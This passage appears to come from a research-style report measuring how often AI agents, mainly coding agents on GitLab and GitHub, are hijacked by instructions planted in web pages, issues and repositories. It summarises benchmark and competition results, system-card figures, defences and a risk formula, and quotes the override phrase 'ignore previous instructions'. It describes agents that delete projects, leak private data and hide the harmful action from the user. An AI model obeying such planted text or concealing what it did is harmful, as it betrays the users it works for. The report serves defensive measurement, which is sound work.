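Each agent faced 84 tests, which combined each attacker goal with two user tasks and two ways of planting the text. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent had started on the attacker's task. Ordinary software then checked on the site whether the attacker's goal had been achieved, for example whether the project was gone.

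| Model running the agent | Began the attacker's task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 | 14 of 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 43 of 84 | 2 of 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42 of 84 | 3 of 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 of 84 | 2 of 84 |
| GPT-4o | 19 of 84 | 1 of 84 |

Most agents that began following the planted instructions failed to achieve the attacker's goal, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security through incompetence". Many of the goals took several steps, and the agents clicked on the wrong things or returned to the user's task.

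All the agents in the table except o1 had a warning in their instructions not to obey text on web pages. In one setup, GPT-4o began the attacker's task in 43% of tests without the warning and 23% with it. OpenAI had also trained o1 and GPT-4o-mini to rank instructions by source, with text from tools at the bottom. That training did not protect them well. GPT-4o-mini began the attacker's task in 54% of tests when it received web pages as tool results, compared with 35% in the standard setup. The researchers also changed other software between the two setups, so the ranking may not have caused the increase.

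Knowing what the user had asked for also helped the attacker. When the planted text did not mention the user's task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 began the attacker's task in 32% of tests instead of 50%, and never completed it. But an attacker on a public platform can often guess the task, since someone who sends an agent to a bug report probably wants the report summarised or the bug fixed.

WASP does not cover some of what happened in the real cases. Its attacker cannot supply files, so it does not test how agents handle a hostile repository. None of the attacker's goals on GitLab involves copying private text into a public comment, which is how data leaked in GitLost and in rogerace's attack on Duo.

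### Why WASP's figures are out of date

The tested agents' limited ability gave some protection against hijacking, because agents that often fail at ordinary tasks are also likely to fail at an attacker's. Even without an attack, the o1 agent could finish only 21% of a set of ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks, and the Claude Sonnet 3.5 agent only 2%. Evtimov and colleagues warned that hijacking might become more effective as agents improved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of newer models. Current agents can carry out long series of steps, so one that began an attacker's task would probably finish it.

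But developers have also trained newer models to ignore planted instructions, so fewer agents start following them. These two changes have opposite effects on the completion rate, and WASP's figures are too old to show which effect is larger.

WASP is still in use. *Prismata*, a newer paper listed in Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, uses it alongside adaptive attacks to test a defence for web agents that read reviews, posts and listings.

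### A competition with 464 attackers

WASP's attacks followed a few handwritten templates. Attackers had much more freedom in the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

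Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. Some worked in copies of real open-source repositories or reviewed pull requests in a GitHub-style system. Entrants planted text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it.

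The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Such strategies are useful to attackers on public platforms, who usually can't tell which model a visitor's agent runs on.

Entrants could read the conversation so far, knew which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent's response and revise their text. A real attacker rarely has all of these advantages, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn. But the averages include many failed attempts by beginners, and a few skilled entrants influenced the results disproportionately. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than the average.

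Adaptive attackers have also easily bypassed published defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Dziemian and colleagues cite.

### Success rates for 2026 models

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. It has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, and the harmful outcomes include leaking private data and destroying data. Anthropic published results from the benchmark in September 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

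| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A customer's choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and GitHub's workflows can run models from several companies.

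Gray Swan chose these attacks because they had worked on several models, but nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1. Attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it, so Anthropic leaves out models that entrants had targeted in the competitions to make the comparison fairer. The same tendency suggests that Fable 5.1 would do worse against attackers who had practised on it.

The measured rate also depends on which attacks are used. In the earlier results covered by The Decoder, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, less than half its current figure. Gray Swan's data has since grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the increase.

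Fable 5.1 was weakest when it controlled a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. These lower figures are more relevant to GitLab's and GitHub's own agents, which read mostly through tools. The coding figure partly reflects the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests passed about half of the coding runs to that model. Across all the scenarios, attackers succeeded once in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four times in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. The two rates are similar, though five successes are too few for a precise comparison.

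Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection. It tested the publicly available versions of other companies' models, which may have had safeguards on, so the comparison, if anything, favours the competitors.

VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. When the model controlled a screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

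Anthropic has since strengthened these protections. Its products scan tool output for planted instructions, and a second filter in Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both filters. This should help against an instruction to run a strange command, but it may help less when the harmful action looks routine, such as a review agent posting a comment that contains private code.

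Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had success rates of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are shares of all attempts, attackers may have succeeded at least once in a much larger share of scenarios.

OpenAI's tests gave higher rates, though they used different attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, planted instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI also tested direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. It generated these with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find them, and Sol failed on only about 0.05%. A low rate for direct attacks therefore doesn't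 show that an agent is equally resistant to instructions planted in other people's issues.

Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini to ignore planted instructions, using examples that an automated attacker had generated. SecurityWeek reports that in an email test, an adaptive method that keeps revising its most promising attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The later 9.2% figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from fixed attacks, so it cannot show how much Google has since improved against adaptive ones.

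In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted text diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Minor changes to the interface or context could double the attacks' success rate.

Newer models have appeared since most of these tests. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the Fable 5.2 system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

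### Small rates over many texts

Even a small success rate can become a large risk for an agent that reads a lot of hostile text. Write p for the chance that one hostile text succeeds and n for the number of such texts the agent reads. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, the competition's rate for Claude Opus 4.5, and n is 200, this comes to about 63%. Other values give:

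| Chance per text (p) | 10 hostile texts | 200 hostile texts | 1,000 hostile texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Only hostile texts count towards n. Suppose p is 0.5% and a company's agents read 100,000 public issues and comments in a year. If one in 500 of these texts is hostile, n is 200 and the risk of at least one successful attack is 63%. If one in 10,000 is hostile, n is 10 and the risk is 4.9%.

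Customers can lower p with injection detection that blocks suspicious text, which GitLab offers, or lower n with GitHub's integrity filtering, which removes strangers' text before the agent reads it. The value of p also depends on the type of harm. For data theft, p is zero if the agent has no way to send data out, however easily the model is fooled.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. If an agent ignores a planted comment once, it will probably ignore an identical comment in another project, so 200 copies of one text are less dangerous than 200 different texts.

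In the published figures, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Opus 5's rate of 0.4% for one attempt would grow to 5.8% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 4.8%. For Fable 5, the same formula gives 8.6%, and the measured figure was 6.5%. The difference is clearest for Opus 4.6 controlling a screen. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, yet every attempt failed in 21.4% of cases without safeguards. Some situations are apparently much harder to exploit than others, and repeated attempts add little in the hard ones.

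As an extreme example, suppose hostile text hijacks an agent half the time in 1% of situations and never in the rest. The average p is still 0.5%, but an agent that reads 200 hostile texts in a single situation has only about a 1% chance of being hijacked, because 99% of situations are safe however many texts it reads.

The formula can also give a figure that is too low. Attackers learn from failures, so their later texts may be better than their first ones. Once a text works, they can copy it to many projects, and everyone whose agent runs on the same model may be vulnerable at once. An agent that reads several hostile texts in one session may also be more likely to accept a false claim if they all repeat it.

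Entrants in the competition did not, as a group, become noticeably more successful over time. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. But entrants moved between models and scenarios and had only a few weeks, so an attacker who spends months on one company's agent might improve more.

### How often agents meet hostile text

The laboratory tests measure p much better than n. In WASP, the researchers sent the agent straight to a page with planted text, and in the competition the agent was shown hostile text every time. Neither test measured how often an agent doing ordinary work on GitLab.com or GitHub would come across such text, least of all in an outside project. Nobody appears to have published that figure.

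The nearest evidence covers the whole web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

Site operators had written 81% of the instructions, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect bots. Only 220 came from users' comments on forums, blogs and social media, and these appeared on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. Many of the instructions were more of a nuisance than a danger, and the most common kind was to return random numbers.

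These counts probably understate the risk on code platforms. A search for stock phrases would miss ordinary-looking requests like the one used in GitLost, or the short line that sent Docker's assistant to another page. Attackers also choose where to plant their text, and one who wants a company's private code will put it in an issue that the company's agent is likely to read.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often the instructions worked, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, rates fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The way a tool presents a stranger's issue to the agent may therefore also affect p.

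GitLab and GitHub are better placed to measure n than outside researchers, because both already log some of what their filters catch. They could publish separate figures for how often the filters flag text in outside projects and in a customer's own projects. These figures would include false alarms and miss well-disguised attacks, so someone would still have to check a sample by hand, including text the filters let through.
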